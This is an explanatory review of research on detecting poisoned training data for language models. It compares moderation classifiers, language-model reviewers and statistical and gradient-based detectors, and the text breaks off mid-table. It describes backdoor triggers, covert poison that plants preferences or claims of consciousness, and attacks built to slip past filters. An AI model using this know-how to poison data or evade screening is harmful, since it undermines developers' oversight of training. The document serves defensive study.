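In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard on five sets of 100 training examples each. It flagged 87 examples in the first set, which paired harmful instructions with harmful answers, and 7 in the second, which contained disguised harmful material. The other three sets looked harmless, but the researchers had chosen or written the examples for their tendency to weaken a model's refusals. Llama Guard flagged none of these 300.

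These rates are approximate because each set has only 100 examples. The true detection rate for openly harmful examples could plausibly be from 79% to 92%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Li and colleagues do not say which version of Llama Guard they used.

Even catching 87% of openly harmful examples may not be enough. If an attacker planted 250 of them, about 33 would remain after screening, and 20 were sufficient in some of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. If the examples were disguised, more than 230 would remain.

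How much the missed examples matter depends on how they affect a model trained on them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models from 2023 and 2024 on each set, first alone and then mixed with 1,900 ordinary examples. They gave each resulting model 330 harmful prompts, and a language model rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The table shows the range of average ratings across the three models.

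| Training data | Flagged by Llama Guard | Harm rating, set alone | Harm rating, mixed with ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | 1.13–1.69 | – |
| Ordinary data only | – | – | 2.20–2.74 |
| Openly harmful | 87 of 100 | 4.46–4.65 | 4.36–4.64 |
| Disguised | 7 of 100 | 3.58–4.32 | 2.55–3.94 |
| Harmless-looking (three sets) | 0 of 300 | 1.84–3.46 | 2.23–3.05 |

Ordinary data alone weakened the models' refusals. Mixing in the harmless-looking sets added at most 0.33 to the rating, and in some cases nothing, so missing them does little harm beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning. Missing the disguised set is more serious. It added only 0.30 on Llama 2, the oldest model, but about 1.2 on each of the other two. The openly harmful set added the most, about 2 points on every model, so moderation does remove the most damaging of these examples.

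Li and colleagues also tested a common quality filter that was not designed to find poison. A small language model rates the quality of training examples, and developers discard the lowest-rated ones. In the mixture of 100 openly harmful and 1,900 ordinary examples, discarding the bottom 10% removed 70 of the harmful ones. Discarding the bottom 30% removed 94, but also more than 500 ordinary examples. The filter caught them because many openly harmful examples are also badly written. It failed on the disguised set, where more than 90 of the 100 harmful examples survived even when the researchers discarded 90% of the data. The researchers had prepared that set with this filter in mind, so a less careful attacker would do worse.

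### How a language-model reviewer screens a dataset

A moderation classifier can only look for the harms on its list, whereas a reviewer model tries to work out what is wrong with the dataset without such a list. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested a two-stage reviewer that used the language model GPT-5.1-mini for both stages.

In the first stage, the reviewer receives up to 1,000 random examples as a numbered list. The prompt describes the dataset's purpose and asks whether someone has poisoned it and, if so, what the poison is meant to achieve. It also states that the dataset may be clean and that false alarms matter as much as misses. The reviewer then writes a list of suspicious themes, with instructions for telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

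In the second stage, the model checks each example in the dataset separately against the list of themes, and the developer removes those that fit. An informed reviewer skips the first stage and works from a description of the attack, including its target, its method and some sample signs of poisoning.

The first stage can fail when poison is rare. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain two or three on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. If the same 250 are in a dataset of a million, that chance rises to 78%. With no poisoned examples in the sample, the reviewer would have nothing to base its themes on, and the second stage would search for the wrong thing. A developer could draw several samples, but the reviewer would still have to detect one or two odd examples among a thousand.

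Draganov and colleagues compared the reviewer with a simpler detector based on word frequency. This calculates a ratio for every word *w* in the suspect dataset:

ratio(*w*) = *f*(*w*, suspect) / (*f*(*w*, reference) + 1/*N*)

Here *f* is the word's share of all words in a dataset, and *N* is the size of a reference dataset that the developer trusts. The added 1/*N* prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset. The informed version uses a clean counterpart of the poisoned dataset as its reference, which real developers do not have, so that any difference in wording should come from the poison.

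### Poison with readable content

The researchers first checked that the filters worked on known attacks. One test set contained a conventional backdoor triggered by the made-up word "BadMagick". Another used a collection of facts to give a model the persona of Adolf Hitler, and a third concerned Israeli dishes. Two more hid encoded answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent-looking replies. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

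| Dataset | Informed filters? | Word frequency | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagick" backdoor | No | 100%, 0.0% | 100%, 6.0% |
| Hitler persona | Yes | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Yes | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Encoded answers (two sets) | Yes | Not tested | 100%, 0% |
| Clean short answers | No | –, 3.6% | –, 7.8% |

The reviewer found every poisoned example in all five sets, including the dishes set, where the word-frequency filter found none. It had no description of the attack when it reviewed the backdoor set, so that result is the closest to a real developer's situation.

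The uninformed reviewer also flagged many clean examples. It flagged 6.0% of those in the backdoor set, and according to Draganov and colleagues, these had no trigger but were misaligned anyway. A developer might be glad to remove them, except in safety data, where harmful examples can be legitimate. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 7.8% of clean short answers that the reviewer flagged.

At these rates, rare poison would be hard to pick out. If a dataset of 100,000 examples contained 250 poisoned ones, and an uninformed reviewer found all of them with a false positive rate of 6.0%, only 4% of the examples it flagged would be poisoned. For an informed reviewer that also found all of them, with the 0.07% rate from the persona set, the figure would be 78%. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different datasets. But the uninformed reviewer found all of the "BadMagick" poison,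 so for this kind of attack, giving the reviewer a description may mainly reduce false alarms.

The encoded-answer sets were an easier test than their perfect scores suggest. Each set mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions, and the encoded examples had a distinctive prompt format. The reviewer, here the larger GPT-5, could have separated the two groups by that format alone, and it also had the codebook. A harder test would have included harmless examples in the same format.

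### Covert poison

The main experiment used data without such visible signs. Draganov and colleagues used the prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. Their poisoned datasets seemed to teach a model only to answer briefly, but training on one also made the model favor one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The examples did not openly refer to the target. A typical one pairs a question about what an API is with the answer "A software intermediary."

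The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on these datasets. They asked each model 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean short answers named it 0.25% of the time on average, so almost any clear preference for a target is a sign of the poison.

The filters found very little of it:

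| Filter | Reagan | Stalin | Catholicism | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, uninformed | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Reviewer, uninformed | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Reviewer, informed | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

None of these detection rates exceeds 6%. The uninformed word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of clean short answers, so its 4% to 5% here is barely better than flagging examples at random. The uninformed reviewer did worse, flagging a smaller share of every poisoned dataset than of the clean one. A developer who used its flags to compare suppliers would have trusted the supplier of the poisoned data. The reviewer chose new themes for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference in flag rates.

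The word-frequency filter removed examples containing computer code and formatting marks. The uninformed reviewer apparently flagged general signs of misbehaviour. From the Catholicism dataset, it removed random passwords, the first digits of a credit card number and an invented headline about an actor's death, none of which has an obvious connection with religion.

The informed reviewer's choices made more sense. In the UK dataset, for example, it flagged an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids and one that spelled "optimisation" with an *s*. In the Reagan dataset it flagged a holiday in California, and in the Stalin dataset the password "Vostok77". These are plausible traces of the target, but they made up only a small part of each dataset, and models trained without them still picked up the preference.

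### What happened after filtering

A defence with a low detection rate might still work if it removes a few important examples, so Draganov and colleagues trained models on the data that each defence left behind. Their eleven defences include a control that removes a random 10% of the examples, the four filters in the table above, and paraphrasing, in which GPT-5.1-mini rewrites every answer.

Another four represent each example as a list of numbers and look for unusual points or groups, as the next section explains. The last is an informed classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled samples of the poison. They tested these five only on GPT-4.1 Mini, so all eleven can be compared on that model. The figures show how often the model named the target after training.

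| Defence | Reagan | Stalin | Catholicism | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 65% | 66% | 46% |
| Random removal (control) | 78% | 59% | 66% | 36% |
| Word frequency, uninformed | 84% | 59% | 72% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 84% | 57% | 68% | 34% |
| Reviewer, uninformed | 62% | 47% | 74% | 34% |
| Reviewer, informed | 68% | 55% | 46% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 22% | 32% | 52% |
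| Activation clustering | 64% | 49% | 56% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 65% | 72% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 57% | 56% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 76% | 50% | 32% |
| Informed classifier | 56% | 0% | 34% | 36% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because random removal alone changed the UK figure by 10 points and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat every run. Most of the filters cannot be distinguished from the control. Averaged over all four models and all four targets, the target rate was 55.7% after random removal, 47.7% after the informed reviewer and 35.9% after paraphrasing. All three are far above the 0.25% rate after clean training.

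Paraphrasing had the largest effect of the six defences that the team tried on every model. It changes clean and poisoned answers alike and flags nothing, so it is not a detector, but it helps to narrow down where the poison is. If the preference depended on the exact words of the answers, rewriting them all should have removed it. However, many rewrites changed little. For example, "Spending exceeds revenue" became "Expenditures exceed revenues", which kept the content and the clipped style. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn associations between a target and subtle habits of wording and framing, and that some of these habits survive a rewrite. They have not identified which features produce the preference.

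The most interesting exception is the informed classifier, which sorted examples into five groups, one clean and one for each target. The filter discarded everything the classifier did not label clean. The paper's main account gives its accuracy as about 30% and the more detailed account gives 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. This is poor, but it shows that the poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. The classifier recognised the Stalin examples best, and filtering with it eliminated the Stalin preference, roughly halved the Catholicism figure and left the UK figure unchanged.

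Draganov and colleagues say that even someone who knows exactly how their attack works cannot filter it out. The Stalin result is a counterexample on one model, but it required thousands of labelled samples of the same poison, which a real developer would not have. A developer might also lose a good deal of clean data, because the classifier was unreliable at recognising clean examples.

### Limits of the test

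The datasets were fully poisoned unless the researchers state otherwise. This is a severe test of a filter, because any examples it leaves behind are all poisoned, and the strength of this attack depended on the poisoned share. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant across dataset sizes.

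In a mixed dataset, a mediocre detector might therefore help more. Suppose half the examples are poisoned, and a detector flags 60% of those and 30% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged examples would reduce the poisoned share from 50% to 36%. The informed classifier might do about this well, but the other filters probably would not, since they flagged clean and poisoned data at similar rates where the two can be compared.

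Draganov and colleagues did test one kind of mixture, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples to build a backdoor in which references to Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. The backdoor survived both the informed reviewer and paraphrasing. But half the examples were poisoned, a far higher share than an outsider could expect to plant in most datasets.

The planted behaviour was also a preference for a person, country or religion, not a safety violation. In a separate experiment, training on similar data made a model more likely to claim to be conscious or to be smarter than people and other models. It claimed to be conscious 56% of the time, compared with 16% after clean training, and claimed to be smarter 100% of the time, compared with 10%. The method can therefore plant more than preferences, but this experiment did not test any detectors or show that similar data could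 make a model comply with harmful requests.

Human reviewers might also notice something that the filters missed. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test this with human reviewers. A more capable reviewer model might also do better, since GPT-5.1-mini was small and much stronger models now exist. But a stronger model can help only if there are signs of poisoning in the text, and the informed reviewer was already told what to look for.

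### Auditing the models after training

Since the filters had failed, Draganov and colleagues tried to detect the poison by questioning the trained models. They used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation. They also asked each model direct questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. In a third test, which was possible only with the two open models, they supplied the first words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue.

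Direct questions worked best on the models with a constant preference for Reagan. GPT-5 judged that something was off in all of these evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. The supplied openings raised suspicion in 60% of cases for Gemma-3 and 100% for OLMo-2, compared with 40% for the clean model. Petri's scores barely separated the poisoned models from the clean one. With its standard prompts, the clean model scored 6.4 out of 10 for needing attention, and the four poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8.

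Even when the judge was suspicious, it seldom identified the cause. After direct questions, its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of cases for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two models. A developer would know that a model had a problem without knowing which data to remove. The judge also flagged a clean model 30% of the time, which would make it harder to audit many models.

The backdoored models were harder to catch. Direct questions raised suspicion in 20% of cases for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. Only Gemma-3 stood out, at 80%, and no explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. This is what one would expect of a working backdoor, because the questions did not contain the trigger.

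### When knowing the attack helps

A description of the attack was useful when it told the reviewer what to look for in a single example. A reviewer that knows about a persona built from facts about Hitler can check each fact. The same applies to much of the poison in safety data. If a developer learns that an attacker has paired harmful questions with compliant answers after a certain phrase, a reviewer can look for that combination and leave ordinary refusals alone. The reviewer would probably make far fewer mistakes than a moderation classifier, which isn't designed to look for the phrase.

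Developers could prepare for this by describing every attack they know of and running an informed reviewer for each. At false-alarm rates like the 0.07% on the persona set, ten such reviewers would together flag less than 1% of the clean data. The plan depends on the attacker using a known method, and each additional description requires another pass through the whole dataset.

With the covert data, describing the poisoning's target and method to the reviewer raised its detection rate from about 1% or less to between 1.4% and 5.8%. Each answer contained little evidence of poisoning. For example, "9.8 N" is a correct, brief answer to a physics question, and a clean model might write the same. The poisoned dataset may differ from a clean one only by a slight bias spread over thousands of such answers, which the reviewer cannot detect in its second stage because it reads them one at a time.

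Visible content was also a poor guide to how strongly a dataset affected a model. Draganov and colleagues used a different method to make some comparison datasets that openly expressed affection for the target. Models trained on those named the target or something closely related at most 26% of the time, and usually less than 20%. The covert datasets changed the models more, even though a reviewer would have found them much less alarming.

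## Can poison be found by the statistical pattern it leaves in a dataset?

A poisoned example that looks normal on its own may still stand out when a detector compares it with the rest of the dataset. An attacker usually plants many examples that teach the same behaviour, so they may resemble one another and differ from clean ones. Statistical detectors look for such a group. In several tests on images, film reviews and translations, these detectors found nearly all of the poison, but in a September 2026 test on maths data, five of the nine detector settings found none. Almost none of the evidence comes from safety data, where clean examples such as refusals can also form tight groups.

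### Clustering a model's activations

Raw pixels or words often vary too much for a small poisoned group to show up. Two methods from 2018 therefore compare activations, the numbers that the units inside a neural network compute while processing an example. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed this procedure for classifiers:

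1. Train a classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the examples under each label into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

Suppose an attacker has put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The classifier learns to give these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it relies on different features to do so, and this difference should be visible in its activations.

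The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always returns two groups, even when all the data is clean. The most reliable check was to train a new classifier without the suspicious cluster and have it label the examples left out. It mostly gave clean examples the label they had in the dataset, and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. Examples with a clean label split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a poisoned cluster's share of the examples with its label was about the share that had been poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the method to healthcare images, treats the smaller cluster as suspicious only if it holds at most 35% of the examples.

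When 10% of the examples under each label were poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up word. However, these datasets contained many poisoned examples, and those under each label shared one trigger. If only one example in 400 were poisoned, splitting the examples into two groups would more likely separate them by some ordinary difference among the clean ones.

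### The spectral score, worked through

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a classifier's internal representation of each example, but they score examples instead of grouping them. For each label, they subtract the mean representation, find the direction in which the examples vary most, and square each example's projection on that direction:

score(*x*) = ((*r*(*x*) − *r̄*) · *v*)²

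Here *r*(*x*) is the representation of example *x*, *r̄* is the mean representation, and *v* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of greatest variance. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the classifier.

Suppose a dataset has four clean points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned points at (5, 0). The mean is (1.67, 0) and the points vary most horizontally, so each point's score is its squared horizontal distance from the mean. If the attacker moves both poisoned points to (1, 0), the mean shifts to (0.33, 0) and the points still vary most horizontally.

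| Point | Score with poison at (5, 0) | Score with poison at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (both) | 11.11 | 0.44 |
| Clean (−1, 0) | 7.11 | 1.78 |
| Clean (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Clean (1, 0) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

When the poison is at (5, 0), the poisoned points score highest. When it is at (1, 0), they score below the clean point at (−1, 0), so the developer would remove that clean point first. The poisoned points also have the same score as the clean point at (1, 0), so no cut-off could separate them from it.

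Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups almost completely if

‖*μ*(clean) − *μ*(poison)‖² ≥ 6*σ*²/*ε*

where the *μ*s are the group means, *σ*² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share. In the example, *σ*² is 0.5 and *ε* is one third, so the squared distance has to be at least 9. It is 25 when the poison is at (5, 0) and 1 when it is at (1, 0).

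The formula's condition is harder to meet when poison is rare. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the means have to be about 11 standard deviations apart to meet it. At 0.25%, or 250 examples in 100,000, the distance rises to about 49. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method can work at shorter distances. But rare poison adds little to the total variance, so the direction of greatest variance may reflect something harmless, such as the length or language of the text.

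The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label, fit this account. With the team's main type of network, the method missed at most 7 of 500 poisoned images added to a label. When the team added 250, it missed up to 57, although in many runs it missed none. With a second type of network, it missed 23 of 500 in one run. Retraining without the removed images almost eliminated the backdoor. Combining cats and dogs into a single label, to make the clean images more varied, did little harm.

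The method also removes many clean examples. The developer sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples and removes one and a half times that many from every label, because any label could be the poisoned one. With ten labels and a limit of 250, the developer removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of which are clean.

### Later attacks and language data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, did much worse on some later attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test gave the detector the poisoned label and let it flag 135 images per set, but it found no poisoned images in most sets and about half of them in the best case. In a comparison in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), activation clustering cut the success rate of one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 4%,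 but left three others essentially unchanged at 89% to 94%. The poisoned images in those tests had correct labels, so they lacked the mismatch between image and label that both methods exploit.

Safety data for a language model usually has no class labels to sort by. Reddy and colleagues point out that statistical detectors suit poison that shares a label and forms a separable cluster. Developers can still apply these detectors to a language model's activations, but on the covert preference data of Draganov and colleagues, spectral signatures, activation clustering and two related methods, SPECTRE and isolation forest, did little better than removing examples at random. SPECTRE rescales the data using statistics that a few outliers cannot easily distort. Isolation forest makes random cuts through the data and flags the points that take few cuts to separate from the rest.

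Isolation forest also failed on the poisoned image preferences that Duan and colleagues studied. Its AUC was 0.417 on the preferred images and 0.389 on the difference between the two images in a pair. Both are below chance, so the poisoned pairs tended to look more typical than the clean ones.

The share of poisoned data affects detection in text models too. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on three code-writing models with up to 20% of the data poisoned. For two of the models, detection improved steadily as the share rose from 5% to 20%. These shares are far above the 0.25% in the case of 250 poisoned examples in 100,000.

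### Looking for repeated wording in the responses

A newer method compares the words of the responses instead of a model's activations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, represent each response by its TF-IDF weights. In its basic form, the weight of a word *w* in a response is

TF-IDF(*w*) = (count of *w* in the response) × log(*N* / *N*(*w*))

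where *N* is the number of responses and *N*(*w*) the number that contain *w*. Common words such as "the" get weights near zero, and rarer words count for more. If an attacker's responses all contain the same unusual sentence, their weights will be similar and they will form a compact cluster. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A small reference model, trained separately for the same task, answers every prompt in the dataset.
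2. The detector splits each response in the dataset into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the reference answer. If any sentence scores below 10%, the example is suspicious.
3. The detector converts the suspicious responses to TF-IDF weights and sorts them into clusters.
4. It keeps the cluster whose members are most spread out, on the assumption that clean responses vary more, and discards the others.

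The detector was tested on Chinese–English translation and on questions about short texts. Between 1% and 5% of the examples were poisoned with one of three kinds of trigger, and the planted behaviour was to add a fixed, harmless sentence. The detector was also run on the same datasets without any poison.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share removed when nothing was poisoned |
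|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (IWSLT2017) | 96.2%–97.6% | 0.0% | 4.74% |
| Translation (WMT18) | 99.7%–99.8% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Question answering (CoQA) | 95.9%–98.2% | 0.0% | 9.42% |

After Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, was fine-tuned on the filtered data, the backdoors never worked. Without filtering, they worked 80% to 99% of the time. The detector doesn't use Llama 2, so the model's age doesn't affect the detection rates.

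Used alone, the comparison with the reference model flagged 11% to 15% of clean translations, and clustering flagged 23% to 44% of them at the lowest poison rate. Together they flagged almost none, because the comparison removes most of the clean examples, so poison makes up a larger share of what is clustered. In the same study, GraCeFul, a detector that clusters the parameter changes each example would cause in training, found 34% to 100% of the poison and wrongly flagged 2% to 21% of the clean data.

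In a further test on 10,000 translations with 1% poison, the detection rate was only 65.4%, compared with 98.0% in a similar run in the main results, so the clustering may be unstable when poison is rare. The detector also removed up to 9.42% of a dataset that contained no poison, so a developer who sees it discard 5% of a supplier's data can't tell whether the supplier was attacked.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test safety data, where their central assumption that poison forms the compact cluster could be backwards. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 refusals that mostly open with the same apology, and 100 poisoned examples that answer harmful questions on 100 different subjects. The refusals would form the compact cluster, so the detector might discard them and keep the poison. This would not happen if the reference model refused in much the same words, because the detector would then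 never treat the refusals as suspicious. But a good refusal can take many forms, and the researchers acknowledge that comparing open-ended answers with a reference is an unsolved problem.

### Comparing with a few verified examples

The detectors so far have to guess which group is the poisoned one. Han and colleagues remove the guess by starting from a few examples that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned. Their detector, SAGE, scores every other example by its similarity to them:

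score(*x*) = Σ(poisoned) exp(*τ* × sim(*x*, *j*)) / Σ(all) exp(*τ* × sim(*x*, *j*))

The numerator sums over the verified poisoned examples *j*, and the denominator sums over all verified examples. The similarity, sim, is at most 1 and comes from a separate neural network that the researchers trained on other images. The constant *τ* controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. SAGE removes an example if its score is 0.5 or more.

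For instance, suppose there are 20 verified clean examples and 2 verified poisoned ones, and *τ* is 13. An image with a similarity of 0.5 to every clean example and 0.9 to both poisoned ones scores 0.95, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned ones is 0.6 instead, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE used 22 verified images of this kind, and 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. It found 480 to 500 of the poisoned images on average, depending on the attack (96% to 100%). It also removed about 270 to 510 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.6% to 1.0%. The paper reports "false positives" of 35.4% to 50.8% because it measures the share of removed images that were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, where 250 of 100,000 images were poisoned, SAGE found only 126 of them but removed just 61 clean images (0.06%).

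SAGE removed about 200 clean images when the team gave it the same number of clean examples from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when the team drew the examples at random. By analogy, a developer screening safety data would probably need verified clean refusals, preference comparisons and jailbreak samples, since a detector with no clean jailbreak samples for comparison could easily flag a clean one as poison.

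Finding verified poison is harder. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of subtly altered poisoned images, and one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones was enough to push a detector's performance below chance. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident, when investigators have confirmed a few poisoned examples and want to find the rest. The results are all for images, and Han and colleagues say that other kinds of data would need their own tests.

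### A test on crowdsourced data

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, ran a test closer to what a language model developer would face. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones from a public set of maths problems. The poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model leak other contributors' questions, and each one read like an ordinary contribution.

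The study applied three detectors of unusual text, CVDD, DATE and SIK, to the instructions, the responses, and both together. Each removed duplicate texts and then flagged the most unusual 2%. That cut-off matches the true share of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. A language-model reviewer also judged whether each example was relevant, responsive and safe, and whether it exposed private information or tried to get around safeguards. The table gives the detection rate, followed by the precision.

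| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0%, 0% | 38.8%, 36.9% | 14.3%, 13.6% |
| DATE | 40.0%, 2.0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| SIK | 0%, 0% | 2.0%, 2.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Language-model reviewer | – | – | 4.1%, 1.7% |

Five of the nine detector settings found nothing. On the responses, SIK did no better than flagging 2% of them at random, while CVDD did clearly better than chance, with a false positive rate of about 1.3%, but missed most of the poison.

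The reviewer did slightly worse than chance. Its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged around 240 examples to find about four poisoned ones, a false positive rate of nearly 5%. Its instructions covered harmful or irrelevant content, and the poisoned examples contained little of either.

DATE's 40.0% on the instructions is less impressive than it looks, because it flagged about 100 instructions with a precision of 2% and so found only about two poisoned ones. If those two were 40% of the total, only about five different poisoned instructions remained after deduplication, which makes the two zeros in the same column weak evidence against CVDD and SIK. Such a small number also suggests that each poisoned instruction had appeared about 20 times in the original data. Counting repeated instructions might have found them, if clean contributors did not repeat themselves as often.

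The test therefore shows only that general-purpose detectors of unusual text mostly missed this poison, not that the poison left no statistical pattern. It covered one kind of poison in one maths dataset. Furukawa and Oprea did not try the TF-IDF method, which looks for similarity among responses. That method might not have helped, since nothing suggests that the poisoned responses shared a fixed sentence.

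### Can attackers adapt, and at what cost?

In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade activation clustering. They argued that an attacker who controls only the data would have to make poisoned examples that produce activations similar to those of clean ones, without knowing how the developer will design or train the network. They added that the question needed more work.

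*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to evade filters that remove poisoned data. The attacks got past a broad range of these filters, including detectors based on nearest neighbours and on the main directions of variance. Poisoning 3% of the data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attacks reduced the classifiers' general accuracy and did not install backdoors, so they do not directly refute the case for activation clustering, which is a method for detecting backdoors.

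*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) found that, across a diverse set of existing backdoor attacks on images, poisoned and clean examples separated inside the model, as the detectors require. But it also presented new attacks that avoided this separation, and the detectors performed poorly against them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same objection to filters that expect poison to lie far from clean data.

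Koh and colleagues found that many existing attacks failed against the filters they tested because the attackers had not planned for filters. A filter can therefore stop careless attackers and force others to do more work. It is an open question how much weaker an attack becomes when its designer makes the poison look clean.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for datasets of images paired with text. It is based on the idea that a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model in the same direction, or the much larger clean dataset will outweigh it. The detector looks for signs of that shared push, such as the same phrase recurring across many examples, or similar images paired with unrelated text. It ranks the examples on six such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the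 poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

The reply only partly succeeds. The researchers describe the link between a shared push and their six measures as a prediction to test, not a guarantee. TraceGuard missed some attacks designed with full knowledge of it, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison. Han and colleagues see a similar weakness in SAGE but did not test it. An attacker doesn't know which examples an expert will verify, but could make the poisoned examples less alike, though this would somewhat weaken each one.

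Removing 5.4% of clean data may be acceptable for image captions from the web, which are plentiful. The loss could be greater for safety data, because refusals repeat the same phrases across unrelated questions, which is one of the signs TraceGuard flags as suspicious.

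## Can a detector trace which examples push a model toward unsafe behaviour?

Gradient attribution scores a training example by how it would change the model, regardless of its content or its similarity to other examples. This makes it useful for finding poisoned examples that read like ordinary data. In several experiments, removing the highest-scoring examples made models moderately safer, and sometimes worked better than filtering by content. But developers usually need samples of the unsafe behaviour they are concerned about before they can compute scores, and a high score does not show that anyone planted the example.

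### From one training step to an influence score

A model's loss on an example is high when the model assigns a low probability to the example's answer. The gradient of the loss contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which makes the answer more likely.

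The same step also changes the loss on other text. Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient for a training example *z*, and *g*(*h*) the gradient for a harmful answer *h*. After one training step on *z* with learning rate *η*,

fall in loss on *h* ≈ *η* × (*g*(*z*) · *g*(*h*))

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If the inner product is positive, training on *z* makes the harmful answer more likely, even if *z* looks harmless, such as a recipe.

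One step is a rough guide to a whole training run, because later examples may undo it. An influence function asks about the finished model: how would the loss on *h* change if *z* had counted slightly more in training? At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. Giving *z* a little extra weight *ε* adds a pull of *ε* × *g*(*z*), and the parameters shift until the rest of the data pulls back equally hard. That shift is −*ε* × *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), where *H* is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The effect on *h* per unit of extra weight is then

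influence(*z*, *h*) = *g*(*h*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Papers often put a minus sign in front of the formula because they measure the rise in loss. Here, a positive score means that more of *z* would make the harmful answer more likely. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation, which assumes that training has reached a single best solution. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the formula is an approximation.

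The Hessian is also very large, with 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Researchers therefore either approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out and use the plain inner product.

A model with two parameters shows the difference this makes. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1) for a harmful answer and (1, −1) for a refusal of the same request. The training loss curves six times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so *H* is diagonal with entries 6 and 1.

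| Training example | Gradient | Inner product with harmful answer | Influence | Harmful minus safe |
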